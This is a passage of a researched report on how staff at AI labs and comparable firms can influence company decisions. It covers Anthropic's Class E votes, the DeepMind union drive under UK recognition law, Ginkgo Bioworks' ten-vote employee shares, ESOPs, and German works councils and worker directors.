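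The less favourable reading is that Class E adds votes the founders can expect to win. The founders lead the company and, through its managers, influence hiring, promotions and how much stock each employee receives. They could also explain their side of a dispute to employees every day, whereas the trustees are outsiders whom most staff may never have met. At OpenAI in 2023, 97% of employees sided with the chief executive against a board that had barely explained itself.

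Employees with a lot of Class A stock would often have a financial reason to back the founders, in addition to any loyalty they felt. For example, if the trust's directors wanted to delay a profitable model that the founders wanted to release, the delay might lower the share price. The trust would most need the employees' protection in a dispute like this, but would probably be least likely to get it then.

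The opposite dispute is also possible, in which the trust's directors want the company to earn more and the founders want to hold back a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The founders have already made some commercial sacrifices. Reuters reports that they limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and chose not to build image and video generators. In such a dispute, employees loyal to the founders would favour caution, but their stock would give them a financial reason to side with the trust.

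The comparison with OpenAI may also exaggerate how readily Anthropic's staff would follow their leaders. OpenAI's employees feared that the company would collapse within days, and a large share sale was at risk. A vote on the trust's powers could take place without either threat. Employees would normally have time to read and discuss a written proposal, and the trustees could make their case before the vote. A secret ballot would also make it easier to vote against the founders, because employees would have less reason to fear that a manager would see how they voted.

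Class E seems to restrain the founders more than it gives staff independent power. The founders would probably win a vote on a popular proposal, but they would have to make the proposal openly, and a badly divided staff might defeat it if the rules count employees' votes separately. The founders might therefore compromise with the trust before calling a vote.

The employees' vote would be of little use if the founders and the trust agreed. If both supported releasing a model that most staff thought was unsafe, employees would have no dispute to decide and would have to persuade the executives, warn a regulator or threaten to leave.

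## Google DeepMind's staff shares and union drive

Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, belongs to Google. Google went public in 2004, so DeepMind's staff can already sell their vested shares on the stock market, but those shares carry no votes. Many of the London staff have turned to open letters and a trade union to get a say in company decisions. By December 2026 they were preparing for a ballot that could give them a legal right to bargain, though probably not over the military contracts that started the campaign.

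### Shares without votes

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has three classes of stock. Its annual report for 2024 gives the number of shares in each.

| Class | Votes per share | Shares in early 2025 | Part of all votes | Main holders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 5.8 billion | 40% | Public investors |
| B | 10 | 0.9 billion | 60% | The founders and a few other early holders |
| C | None | 5.5 billion | None | Public investors and staff |

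Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B shares. They hold about 6% of Alphabet's shares but cast just over half of the votes, so they can win a vote even if every other stockholder opposes them.

Staff receive restricted stock units that become non-voting Class C shares as they vest, generally over four years. When Page and Brin proposed this share class in 2012, they told investors that it would let Google keep paying employees in stock without weakening the founders' control.

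An employee who wants votes can sell Class C shares and buy Class A shares, which usually cost almost the same. The small price difference suggests investors put little value on a vote that cannot change a result. Even if every DeepMind employee made the swap, Page and Brin would still hold a majority of the votes.

### Stock that staff can already sell

Google DeepMind staff can sell their Alphabet shares as soon as they vest, unless company policy or insider trading law forbids it. Because the shares trade publicly, staff do not have to wait for an exit or a tender offer, and Google cannot shut critics out of a sale as OpenAI once threatened to do.

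The share price also depends much less on any one decision about AI. Alphabet had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. Many of the staff's complaints concern Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with Israel that Google shares with Amazon and that is reportedly worth $1.2 billion over several years. Even if Google received all of that money in a single year, it would be about 0.3% of Alphabet's annual revenue. If staff persuaded Google to drop the contract and the share price fell by the same 0.3%, an employee with $1 million of Alphabet stock would lose $3,000.

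Alphabet stock therefore gives staff little financial reason to defend a military contract. But they would still lose their salary and unvested shares if they were fired. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) lists high pay and stock options among the reasons unions have been rare in technology. In the United States, 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with 10% in other industries.

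Working for a large company also makes the threat to leave less powerful. OpenAI would have had almost nothing to sell without its staff in November 2023, but Alphabet would still have its search engine if every DeepMind researcher in London resigned. Leaving can also be harder in Britain. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind staff there had contracts barring them from joining a competitor for up to a year, while Google kept paying them. OpenAI's staff had an offer in 2023 to start at Microsoft immediately.

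### The letters about military work

DeepMind's founders tried to limit what Google could do with their work long before the staff organised. When they sold the lab in 2014, they got Google to promise not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. They then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google made a public, company-wide promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

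On May 16, 2024, DeepMind employees sent their leaders a letter about reports of Google's contracts with military organisations. They wrote that the letter was not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict, but it linked to an article about Google's work for the Israeli military. Nearly 200 people signed, about 5% of DeepMind's staff, according to TIME. The Decoder's *Dispute over AI ethics* reported that they asked the company to cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology and to set up new oversight. Google answered that the Nimbus contract was not for military use, but employees found this answer too vague.

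In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the promises about weapons and surveillance that the letter's signatories had accused it of breaking. The letter had also not led to the new oversight they wanted. Employees had no formal part in writing the principles, so Google did not need their agreement to change them.

Letters continued to circulate after staff began to unionise. One opposing a Google deal with the Pentagon had more than 600 signatures by May 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

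### From letters to a union

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU), a British union with a branch for technology workers. In early May 2026, DeepMind employees in that branch voted by 98% to ask Google to recognise the union, which would mean Google agreeing to bargain with it as the staff's representative. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) traces the campaign to the promises Google dropped in 2025. It lists two demands: a right for employees to refuse projects on moral grounds, and an independent body to oversee ethics.

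Fortune pointed out that the 98% figure came from a vote of union members only, and that DeepMind had held no vote of its wider staff. Most people who had joined a union over these issues could be expected to want recognition, so the result is weak evidence of support among the roughly 1,000 London employees the union hoped to represent.

CWU and Unite, a larger union that joined the request, gave Google ten days to reply. In a letter on May 19, Google declined to recognise them voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. The next day, Google said it valued the "constructive and direct dialogue" it already had with employees (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026).

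Employees told Steinhorn that management first argued that unions were undemocratic, and later that staff could legally negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. But the employees described management as "timid" and thought bad publicity had made it more willing to give ground.

Much of that publicity came from Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had taken part in the union effort. Liguori resigned over concern that DeepMind's military contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated decisions to kill, and then published the company's employment terms. One clause banned researchers for life from making negative comments about DeepMind. OpenAI had stopped putting a similar ban in its standard exit papers two years earlier. DeepMind's ban was in the employment contract, so staff accepted it before they knew what they might want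 to criticise.

Google said it would ease the terms for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). By December it was also considering changes to existing contracts, Steinhorn reported. Liguori seems to have achieved more on this point by resigning and publishing the contract than the 2024 letter did on military work. But giving up the clause was a much smaller concession for Google than giving up a customer.

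British law already made part of the clause unenforceable. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, no contract can prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as a report of a crime or a danger to someone's health or safety. The worker must reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest, and the conditions for going to a newspaper are stricter than those for going to a regulator. An employee who only believed that Google should not work for armies would not have had this protection.

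At the start of December 2026, a ballot of about 1,200 London employees was approaching, and organisers hoped that more than half would vote. Steinhorn does not say whether a public body had ordered the ballot or Google had agreed to it.

### How a union can force recognition

British law can require an employer to recognise a union. After a refusal like Google's, the two sides have 20 working days to negotiate, or longer if both agree. If they don't reach an agreement, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, which decides whether the application is valid and which workers it covers (the "bargaining unit"). The committee can then order a ballot.

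When a union applies for recognition, at least 10% of the proposed bargaining unit must normally be members, which is 120 people in a unit of 1,200. The Employment Rights Act 2025 lets ministers lower that figure to as little as 2%. Since April 2026, the union no longer has to show at the outset that most of the unit would probably favour recognition.

The act also removed the requirement that at least 40% of the whole unit vote for the union, which would be 480 of DeepMind's 1,200 employees. A union still needs a majority of the votes cast. If 601 employees vote, 301 can win recognition for the whole unit, although they are only about a quarter of it.

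The process can be slow. In a case involving a ship repair company, the Central Arbitration Committee's *Bargaining Unit Decision* (2026) came more than five months after the union applied, and it settled only which workers the bargaining unit would include. A union that loses a ballot generally must wait three years before applying again to represent much the same group.

CWU and Unite had tried this route at Google before. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records their application concerning Google UK Limited but does not name DeepMind. The application had not led to recognition by May 2026, when a DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that neither DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognised union.

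That campaign had a different origin, the mass layoffs of early 2023, according to CWU's *Google Workers*. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks only for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, the three subjects on which the law can compel an employer to negotiate. Unite adds that a recognised union can consult with the company on health and safety, redundancies, and staff transfers to another employer.

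Management is therefore mostly right about what the unions could legally force it to discuss. But Google could agree to bargain over more. The unions could ask for a right to refuse military work as part of a wider deal, and Google could accept to keep researchers it can't easily replace. Google could also refuse, and the committee could not overrule it.

"Pay" may well include stock, in which case the union could bargain over the size of grants or how quickly they vest. It could not get votes for staff this way, because changing the voting rights of Alphabet's shares would need the founders' support.

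A union doesn't need recognition to call a strike, but British law protects strikers only when their dispute is mainly about employment matters, such as pay, dismissal or how an employer divides work among its staff. A strike for the right to refuse weapons work might qualify because it concerns the employees' own work, but a strike to make Google cancel a contract with a foreign army probably would not.

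### A staff body without a union

Staff could also use the Information and Consultation of Employees Regulations 2004, which don't require a union. In a company with at least 50 employees, 2% of the workforce, with a minimum of 15 people, can request a formal arrangement under which management informs and consults staff. Google has about 7,000 UK employees, so a request would need about 140 of them. If DeepMind's 1,200 London staff count as the workforce of a separate company, 24 would be enough. Employees can keep their names from management by sending them to the Central Arbitration Committee instead of the employer.

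The employer must then organise a process for staff to choose representatives, who negotiate the terms of the arrangement. If they can't agree, default rules apply and employees elect one representative for every 50 staff, up to a maximum of 25. DeepMind's London office would elect 24.

Under the default rules, management must inform these representatives about how the business is likely to develop and consult them about threats to jobs. On decisions likely to bring substantial changes to how work is organised or to contracts, it must consult them with a view to reaching agreement. It can withhold information whose disclosure would seriously harm the business, and after consulting it can go ahead with its original plan without their agreement. A German works council, by contrast, can block some decisions.

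| Matter | What a recognised union can require | What representatives can require under the default rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redundancies | Consultation | Consultation |
| Major changes to how staff work | Bargaining, if they affect pay, hours or holidays | Consultation |
| A right to refuse military projects | Nothing, unless Google agrees to bargain over it | Perhaps consultation, if Google plans a major change in duties |
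| Whom Google sells its models to | Nothing, unless Google agrees to bargain over it | At most, information |

No public account describes DeepMind staff using these regulations, perhaps because the regulations offer only consultation and staff had already spent two years telling management what they thought. The regulations might still help staff get information. If Google planned a large expansion into defence, elected representatives could argue that this was a "probable development" of its activities and that management had to tell them about it.

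An existing staff group could complicate such a request. When the unions launched their campaign, they had to answer employees who asked whether they didn't "already have a Googler Forum". If a staff-approved written agreement set up that forum, and it covers all employees, Google could respond to a request from a small minority by holding a ballot. The request would then fail unless a majority of voters, and at least 40% of all employees, supported it.

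### Whether a union would help

A union's main advantage over a forum is its independence from management. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* argues that only a union can give British staff a "genuinely independent" collective voice. Unite has an obvious interest in making that claim, and elected representatives under the 2004 regulations can be independent too. But a union has its own lawyers, funds and officials, whose careers don't depend on Google.

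British law bars employers from dismissing or penalising an employee for joining a union, and employees don't have to tell a manager that they have joined. A recognised union's representatives can also take paid time off for their duties, and the employer must give them the information they need for bargaining. These rules help staff stay organised between crises. OpenAI's employees had no such organisation when they acted together in 2023, and they took no comparable action half a year later when the company disbanded a safety team.

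The new law has also made recruiting easier. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported that in November 2026, after unions gained a right to enter workplaces, Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, including King's Cross in London. Prospect might bring in employees CWU and Unite had not reached, or compete with them for the same ones.

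A union that wins the ballot will bargain for people who disagree about the technology. Those who joined over Gaza, those who joined over layoffs and those who never joined may want different things. Some presumably think that democracies should have good military AI, and others may care more about how fast the labs are racing to build more powerful models. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American colleagues in the field worry more about AI's threat to humanity than about contracts with war departments. Most of these people could unite behind a demand for higher pay, but they might split over whether to refuse a particular customer.

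A right of refusal avoids some of that disagreement, because an engineer who objected to a project could decline the work and a colleague who approved could take it on. That also limits what the right could achieve. Google could move the work to DeepMind staff outside a London unit of 1,200. They would be the majority, since the 2024 letter's figures imply that DeepMind then had about 4,000 staff. Google's cloud division could also sell a general-purpose model to an army without any new work from DeepMind staff.

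The right would have more force if only a few people could do a job and many of them refused it. Steinhorn says DeepMind's managers worry so much about attrition that the company has avoided layoffs for years. Liguori thinks the labs "cannot afford strikes", because their systems need constant maintenance. This leverage may not last, and some employees want to unionise soon, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

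## Ginkgo Bioworks and other companies whose employee shares carry votes

When Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that engineers cells for other businesses, went public in 2021, it let employees hold stock with ten votes a share, whereas Alphabet pays its staff in shares without votes. But four of Ginkgo's founders own about nine-tenths of the ten-vote stock. The other holders together had about 12% of the company's votes in 2022 and about 6% by 2026.

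### Who may hold the ten-vote shares

Ginkgo went public by merging with a shell company that had raised money on the stock market to buy a private business. The deal valued Ginkgo, which had just over 500 employees, at more than $15 billion (Fortune, 2021).

Ginkgo Bioworks has three classes of common stock. Class A, which the public buys, carries one vote per share, Class B carries ten, and Class C normally carries none. In a 2022 registration statement, the company warned investors that only employees and directors may "acquire and hold" Class B. An outside buyer therefore cannot get the extra votes, and an employee who leaves is no longer entitled to them. Holders can convert Class B shares to Class A one for one at any time.

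High-vote shares usually carry ten votes each. The law firm Cravath surveyed 115 companies that had listed without a controlling shareholder and found that 23% had a high-vote class, and that 92% of those classes carried ten votes a share. Ginkgo was more unusual in who could hold the shares. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, companies typically give them to the founders, to founders and early investors, or to everyone who owned stock before the listing. The last arrangement can include staff but excludes later hires, while Ginkgo's rule let later hires hold high-vote shares too.

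Ginkgo's rule on leaving is also stricter than the rules at some companies. A founder who quit would lose nine-tenths of their votes, as would a lab technician. Facebook's high-vote shares keep their votes if the holder dies, becomes disabled or leaves, according to slides by the law professor Roberto Tallarita.

Ginkgo has linked employee ownership to responsibility for its technology. Ginkgo Bioworks' *Notice of 2023 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2023), sent to shareholders before that year's votes, describes "caring how our platform is used" as a long-standing test for business decisions. It also mentions a sustainability report whose governance chapter was titled "Ownership Is the First Step in Caring". This is a reason to give staff shares, but it does not explain why each share should have ten votes, which benefits whoever already owns the most.

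At Ginkgo, that means four founders: Jason Kelly, the chief executive; Reshma Shetty, the president; Bartholomew Canton, who is married to Shetty; and Austin Che. They hold far more Class B shares than other employees but on the same terms, and Ginkgo has no separate founders' class like the one at Anthropic.

Class B holders also have the sole right to elect a quarter of the directors, as long as Class B makes up at least 2% of all shares. This could have given ordinary staff a seat even while outsiders held most of the company. But according to Ginkgo Bioworks' *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026), the four founders own 91% of the class, and the candidates for its two seats were Kelly and Shetty.

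### How ten votes a share shift control

Suppose a company has 100 shares. Insiders own 15 that carry ten votes each, and the public owns 85 that carry one vote each. The insiders have 150 of the 235 votes, or about 64%, although they would receive only 15% of any dividend.

Ginkgo is close to this example. In April 2026 Class B made up 14.4% of its voting stock and cast 62.8% of the votes.

A class with ten votes per share holds a majority of the votes as long as it makes up more than one in eleven shares, or about 9.1%. The insiders in the example can lose their majority in two ways. If the company issues 65 new one-vote shares to investors, the public will have 150 votes, the same number as the insiders. If the insiders instead sell six of their 15 shares, and those shares drop to one vote each, the public will lead by 91 votes to 90.

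### Did employees gain control?

A 2024 essay by the Collective Intelligence Project predicted that Ginkgo's employees would probably gain majority control of the board over time. The essay does not explain how, but the company's share rules could have this effect. Investors never get Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and people who leave the company lose theirs. If new employees kept receiving Class B shares as pay, votes would gradually move from founders and former employees to current staff.

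Ginkgo Bioworks' *Notice of 2024 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2024) and the company's filings for 2022, 2023 and 2026 give enough share counts to test this. The table shows each group's proportion of all votes.

| Date | Four founders | Other Class B holders | Other Class A holders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2022 | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| April 2023 | 62% | 10% | 28% |
| April 2024 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
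| April 2026 | 58% | 6% | 36% |

The four founders have lost some voting power, but to holders of Class A shares rather than to employees with Class B. The figures for other Class B holders overstate employees' voting power because they include a fifth founder, Thomas Knight, who owned about a sixth of that group's Class B shares in 2023. Some employees also own Class A shares, which the filings do not separate from the public's. Counting those shares would not make the forecast correct, because everyone except the four founders held only 42% of the votes combined in 2026.

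The forecast is true if founders count as employees, since employees then controlled the board from at least 2022. But in that case no change "over time" was needed, and an AI lab that copied the structure would be giving power to its executives.

The mechanism failed mainly because Ginkgo issued very little new Class B stock. Class B shares totaled about 391 million in 2022 and 383 million in 2024, while Class A grew from about 1.1 billion to 1.7 billion. Steven Coen, who became chief financial officer in 2025, was allowed to hold the ten-vote Class B stock but owned only Class A the following spring.

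At the end of 2021, Ginkgo had promised about 194 million shares through options and restricted stock units. If all of them had become Class B shares held by ordinary staff, the founders would have had 48% of the vote in early 2022 instead of 66%, and other Class B holders would have had 37%. This shift is an upper limit, since the founders probably held some of the awards. Still, staff and outside investors could together have outvoted the founders.

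The founders' Class B holding barely changed between 2024 and 2026, while everyone else's fell by 42%. These figures are adjusted for a reverse split in that period, which turned every 40 shares into one, judging by the share counts. Ginkgo's large layoffs during those years probably explain part of the fall, because employees who lost their jobs also lost their right to the extra votes. Others may have sold shares to raise cash.

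To give ordinary staff a majority in 2026, Ginkgo would have had to issue them about 12.6 million Class B shares, equal to a fifth of all its voting stock.

### Votes during the collapse

The merger priced Ginkgo's shares at $10. In 2026 the company was worth about $610 million, according to the data firm Boardroom Alpha, so stock worth $1 million at the listing had fallen to roughly $25,000. Staff who had kept their shares had good reason to question management.

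The four founders held a majority of the votes on every date in the table, so employees could not have changed an ordinary shareholder vote without a founder's help. Companies publish vote totals but not how each person voted, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether staff ever voted as a bloc. The layoffs were in any case a decision for management and the board.

Employees came closest to affecting the outcome of a vote in August 2024, when Ginkgo held a special meeting on the reverse split and two sets of charter changes. One change would shield officers from certain claims for damages, according to Quartr's *Ginkgo Bioworks (DNA) Proxy Filing summary* (2025). The founders had the majority needed to pass the split, but the charter changes needed two-thirds, and Quartr adds that abstentions counted as votes against them.

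The founders had about 60% of the votes that spring, so they needed another 7%. If every other Class B holder had refused, the founders would have had to win over about a quarter of the outside Class A holders. That is not hard if large investors vote, though small shareholders often don't. Employees could have made the changes harder to pass, but they would have needed a lot of help from outside shareholders to block them.

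The fall in the share price could have given staff more voting power. To pay someone $1 million in stock, a company must issue 100,000 shares at $10 each, but four million at 25 cents. If Ginkgo had paid its staff in Class B shares throughout, the collapse would have quickly shifted votes to them when they had the most reason to complain. But Ginkgo mostly issued Class A shares, so the extra shares gave staff little power.

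Ginkgo's staff had more direct access to decisions through a committee unrelated to stock. In July 2022 they elected nine colleagues to a Caring Committee, which examined the benefits, risks and unintended consequences of projects as part of the process for starting them. By the end of March 2023 it had reviewed more than 100 assessments in fields including medicine, agriculture and biosecurity. Ginkgo says the committee's options included a different technical approach and legal limits on a project, but does not describe a power to stop one.

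A shareholder would almost never get to vote on such questions. For an employee worried about a particular project, one of the nine committee seats probably gave more influence than a large holding of Class B shares. The 2023 and 2024 proxy statements opened with several paragraphs about caring at Ginkgo. The 2026 statement has no such section, though that alone does not show that the committee no longer exists.

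### Employee stock ownership plans

Cooper and colleagues studied American employee stock ownership plans. In these plans, the company contributes stock, or cash to buy it, to a trust that credits shares to each worker's account. Some trusts borrow to buy a large block of shares at once and credit them as the company repays the loan.

The trustee is the legal owner of the shares and normally votes them. In some cases federal tax law requires "pass-through" voting, in which workers tell the trustee how to vote the shares in their accounts. Workers at a listed company can do this on every matter put to shareholders, but at a private company the law requires it only for major events such as a merger, recapitalisation, liquidation or sale of substantially all the assets of a business.

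That list does not include electing directors, so workers can own all of a private company through a trust and have no vote on who runs it. The board usually appoints the trustee, who then votes the trust's shares in board elections. The company can even be sold without a worker vote if the buyer purchases the trust's shares directly, because the trustee is then deciding whether to sell the shares rather than how to vote them.

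A company can write broader rights into its plan, including a vote for directors. The law also lets a private company give each worker one vote on the major events, regardless of account size. The trustee then votes all the shares in proportion to the result. That would prevent the concentration at Ginkgo, where a founder has many thousands of times more votes than a new hire.

The trustee's legal duties also limit how cautious such a plan could make a company. Trustees must act prudently and for the benefit of the plan's members, and the US Supreme Court held in *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014) that this means their financial benefit. A trustee could support a safety measure because an accident would destroy the company's value, but could be sued for accepting a lower share price purely to protect the public.

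United Airlines shows that employee ownership can affect who runs a company when it comes with board seats. In 1994 many of its workers accepted pay cuts in return for 55% of its parent company, and pilots, machinists and salaried staff each got one of the 12 board seats. Opposition from the pilots' and machinists' unions helped stop the company's president, John Edwardson, from becoming chief executive in 1998. The workers' influence came from organised unions with their own directors as well as from their shares. That influence did not protect their money when United went bankrupt in 2002.

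### What an AI lab would have to change

Frontier labs need far more outside money than Ginkgo did, and every new voting share they sell reduces the staff's percentage of the vote. In the example with 100 shares, if the company increases its share count by 10% a year and sells all the new one-vote shares to investors, staff lose their majority in the sixth year.

A lab could slow this by selling investors non-voting stock, if they would accept it. Ginkgo's Class C stock gave only weak protection of this kind, because the investment firm Viking, which owned all 288 million Class C shares in 2022, could exchange them for voting Class A shares with about two months' notice. Cravath notes that unequal voting rights have drawn scrutiny from large investors and can keep a company out of major stock indexes. A lab short of cash would find it harder to ignore those investors.

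It would also have to pay new staff in ten-vote shares every year, and stop the founders from dominating that share class. It could cap any one person's votes, or put the founders' stock in a separate class so that other employees elect their own directors. The founders would have to agree to this, probably before the listing, while they still needed to attract staff.

Employees would still lose votes under Ginkgo's rule whenever they sold stock or left the company. Separating votes from money, as Anthropic did with Class E, would let employees keep their votes when they sell stock, but not necessarily when they leave.

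An ownership trust would keep employees from selling their votes, but it could not hold much of a large lab. Tax law generally limits what a company can add to one worker's retirement accounts to $70,000 for 2025. For OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees, that is at most $280 million a year, less than 0.06% of a company worth $500 billion. At that rate and price, the trust would need almost 180 years to buy a tenth of OpenAI. A private lab would also have to buy back departing employees' shares with cash it could otherwise spend on computing power.

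A trust could work better at a lab that set one up while the lab was small and its valuation was low, gave it stock that buyers of later shares could not outvote, and let workers decide how it votes in board elections. The lab would still need to pay most of its researchers' stock outside the trust, because the $70,000 a year the trust could give each of them is about a twentieth of the average stock pay at OpenAI in 2025.

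## Elected worker bodies in Germany and France

Employees in Germany and France can have a formal say in company decisions without owning shares. They elect representatives whose legal rights a company cannot remove by changing its charter. A new hire with no stock has the same vote as a colleague with €10 million of it. These rights are strongest on workplace matters, such as working hours, monitoring and dismissals, and much weaker on what the company sells.

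Germany's system of codetermination combines two forms of elected worker representation. Works councils deal with the management of a particular workplace, while worker directors sit on the supervisory board, which oversees the whole company.

### German works councils

Under Germany's *Works Constitution Act* (2001), workers can elect a works council at any site with at least five permanent employees. Three employees or a union can call a meeting to start the process, and a labour court can step in if the meeting fails. But nobody is required to start the process, and works councils cover only about 40% of German workers (Jäger and Schoefer, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, 2026).

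Employees vote by secret ballot, normally every four years. A site with up to 20 employees elects one representative, and an office the size of Google DeepMind's in London would elect 15. Executive staff cannot take part. These include people who hire and fire on their own authority, and people who largely make their own decisions on matters important to the company's development. An AI lab might argue that its most senior researchers are executive staff, which would exclude some of the employees it would find hardest to replace.

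An employer may not penalise or favour council members because of their role, and it needs the consent of the council or a labour court to dismiss one for serious misconduct. A council member who annoys management is therefore much safer than an employee who signs an open letter.

The employer must give the council the information it needs to do its job. In a company with more than 100 permanent employees, the council also appoints a finance committee, which meets management every month. Management must tell this committee about the company's finances, investment plans, new working methods and any planned takeover. Management can withhold documents that would put trade secrets at risk, which at an AI lab might include the test results of an unreleased model. Council members must keep the business secrets they learn confidential. If those secrets revealed a safety problem, members could raise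 it with management but could not freely take it to a newspaper.

### What a council can block

The employer needs the council's agreement before it acts on some subjects, including working hours, the principles that determine pay, and technology that monitors staff. Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) explains that a decision the employer makes alone on these subjects is not valid.

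If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, and a neutral chair votes only if the others are tied. The committee can therefore override the council's refusal, but the employer cannot decide alone. The employer pays the committee's costs.

| Matter | What the employer must do | What happens if they disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working hours, pay principles or monitoring technology | Get the council's agreement | The conciliation committee decides |
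| Hiring or transferring someone, in companies with more than 20 employees | Get the council's consent, which it can refuse only on listed grounds | The employer can ask a labour court to decide |
| Dismissing someone | Consult the council first | The employer can go ahead, but the employee may be able to stay while suing |
| Using AI in working procedures | Inform and consult the council | The employer decides, unless another rule requires agreement |
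| Closing or reorganising a large part of the business | Consult the council and try to reach a compromise | The employer decides, but the conciliation committee can usually impose compensation for staff |

The rule on pay principles probably lets a works council negotiate how a German employer divides stock grants among its staff. Like a British union, the council could not demand voting rights for those shares.

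The rules on dismissal could matter more to a dissenter. A dismissal is void if the employer did not consult the council first. The council can object on certain grounds, such as that the company could move the person to another job. If it objects and the employee sues, the employer must normally keep the employee on until the case ends. An employee with unvested stock might continue to earn it during that time, whereas an American colleague could lose it on the day of the dismissal.

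### Rights over AI at work

A 2021 reform gave councils specific rights over AI. Employers must tell councils about plans to use AI in working procedures while the councils' suggestions can still affect the plans. The council's power to approve guidelines for hiring, transferring and dismissing staff also applies when the employer uses AI to draft the guidelines.

Councils can also bring in outside experts. They normally have to show that they need one, but the law assumes they do when they have to assess AI. The council must still agree the details with the employer, which must pay for the expert, according to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026). The EU's AI Act separately requires employers to inform worker representatives before using a "high-risk" AI system in the workplace.

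A council cannot use any of these rights to block an AI tool, but it can use the older rule on monitoring. Orrick explains that the rule on employee conduct does not cover ChatGPT, because using it affects how people do their work rather than how they behave. The monitoring rule is broader and can apply even if the employer does not intend to monitor anyone. An employer might therefore need the council's agreement to introduce a coding assistant that records what each engineer asks it.

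At an AI lab, the monitoring rule could protect employees who speak up. A lab trying to trace a leak might want software that tracks who opened which documents. In Germany, the lab would have to negotiate with the works council before installing it.

All these rights concern the AI a company uses in its own work, not the AI it sells. A council's safety duties cover workplace accidents, health at work and environmental protection at the site. If staff feared that a new model would help someone build a weapon, the council could raise the issue with management but would have no right to delay the release.

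Researchers know little even about how councils affect companies' own use of AI. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a project running from November 2025 to September 2028, describes the question as "largely unstudied". It will combine company records with new surveys of employers to find out whether councils change which AI systems German firms adopt and how they use them.

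### Seats on the supervisory board

In large German companies, an executive board runs the business, and a supervisory board appoints, monitors and can dismiss the executives. Workers elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with 501 to 2,000 employees, and half of it in larger ones. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to give staff a third of the seats in November 2023, when it had 770 employees, and half of them two years later, when it had about 4,000.

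Even with half the seats, workers cannot outvote united shareholders. The chair, who is generally a shareholder representative, has a casting vote. If a board of 12 splits six to six, the chair's extra vote lets the shareholders win 7–6. A 1951 law gives workers full parity, without this disadvantage, in coal, mining and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees.

The supervisory board has more influence than a works council over the decisions that worry AI safety staff. Germany's corporate governance code advises companies to involve the board in strategic planning and major financial decisions, and many company charters require its approval for investments above a certain size. Training a frontier model would probably cost enough to need that approval. Worker directors at a German lab could then see the plans, question the executives and vote against the spending.

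Supervisory boards often vote unanimously. This may mean that worker directors win concessions before the vote, or that they give way because they expect to lose, but it is impossible to tell which from the votes alone.

### What worker directors did to companies

In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that codetermination would ruin companies, because workers would consume the firm's assets and investors would stop providing money. One version of this argument is the hold-up problem. Suppose a company could spend €100 million on a machine that has no resale value and brings in €120 million. If workers can later bargain for a quarter of that revenue, the owners get back only €90 million, so they don't buy the machine. If the prediction were right, worker directors would be especially damaging to AI labs, which have to invest heavily in computing power.

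Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, tested this prediction using a change in German law. Before August 10, 1994, nearly all German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, even if they had few employees. A reform removed this requirement for corporations founded on or after that date, unless they had more than 500 employees. Older corporations had to keep their worker directors.

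Jäger and colleagues compared corporations founded in the two years before the reform with those founded in the two years after it. The first group was slightly older, which might itself affect pay or investment, so they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules did not change.

| Outcome | Firms with worker directors compared with those without | How certain the result is |
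| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay, adjusted for the mix of workers | 0.4% to 2.3% higher | Consistent with no effect; the main estimates rule out more than about 4% |
| Output per worker | 2% to 8% higher | Consistent with no effect |
| Buildings, equipment, patents and other fixed assets per worker | About 56% to 80% higher | Statistically significant in some versions, but the true difference could be small |
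| Profitability | No clear difference | The data do not include dividends |

The results on capital are the opposite of what the hold-up theory predicts, though they are too imprecise to show how much worker directors increase investment. Estimates for total fixed assets, rather than assets per worker, were also positive but not statistically significant. The pay results suggest workers did not use their seats to take a much larger share of the company's income. In the United States, by comparison, union members typically earn 10% to 20% more than similar non-union workers.

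Jäger and colleagues also found no sign that founders had delayed incorporating, or chosen another type of company, to avoid the rule.

A Finnish study had somewhat similar results. In 1991 Finland gave workers a right to representation in companies with at least 150 employees. Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared firms that had 150 to 250 employees before the reform with firms that had 50 to 149. After 1991, pay fell relative to the average worker's in both groups. By 1997 it had dropped to the average in the smaller firms but was still about 2% above it in the larger ones. Productivity improved, and they found no harm to investment or firms' survival. Finnish companies and their workers negotiate the form of representation, which is often closer to sharing information than to sharing power.

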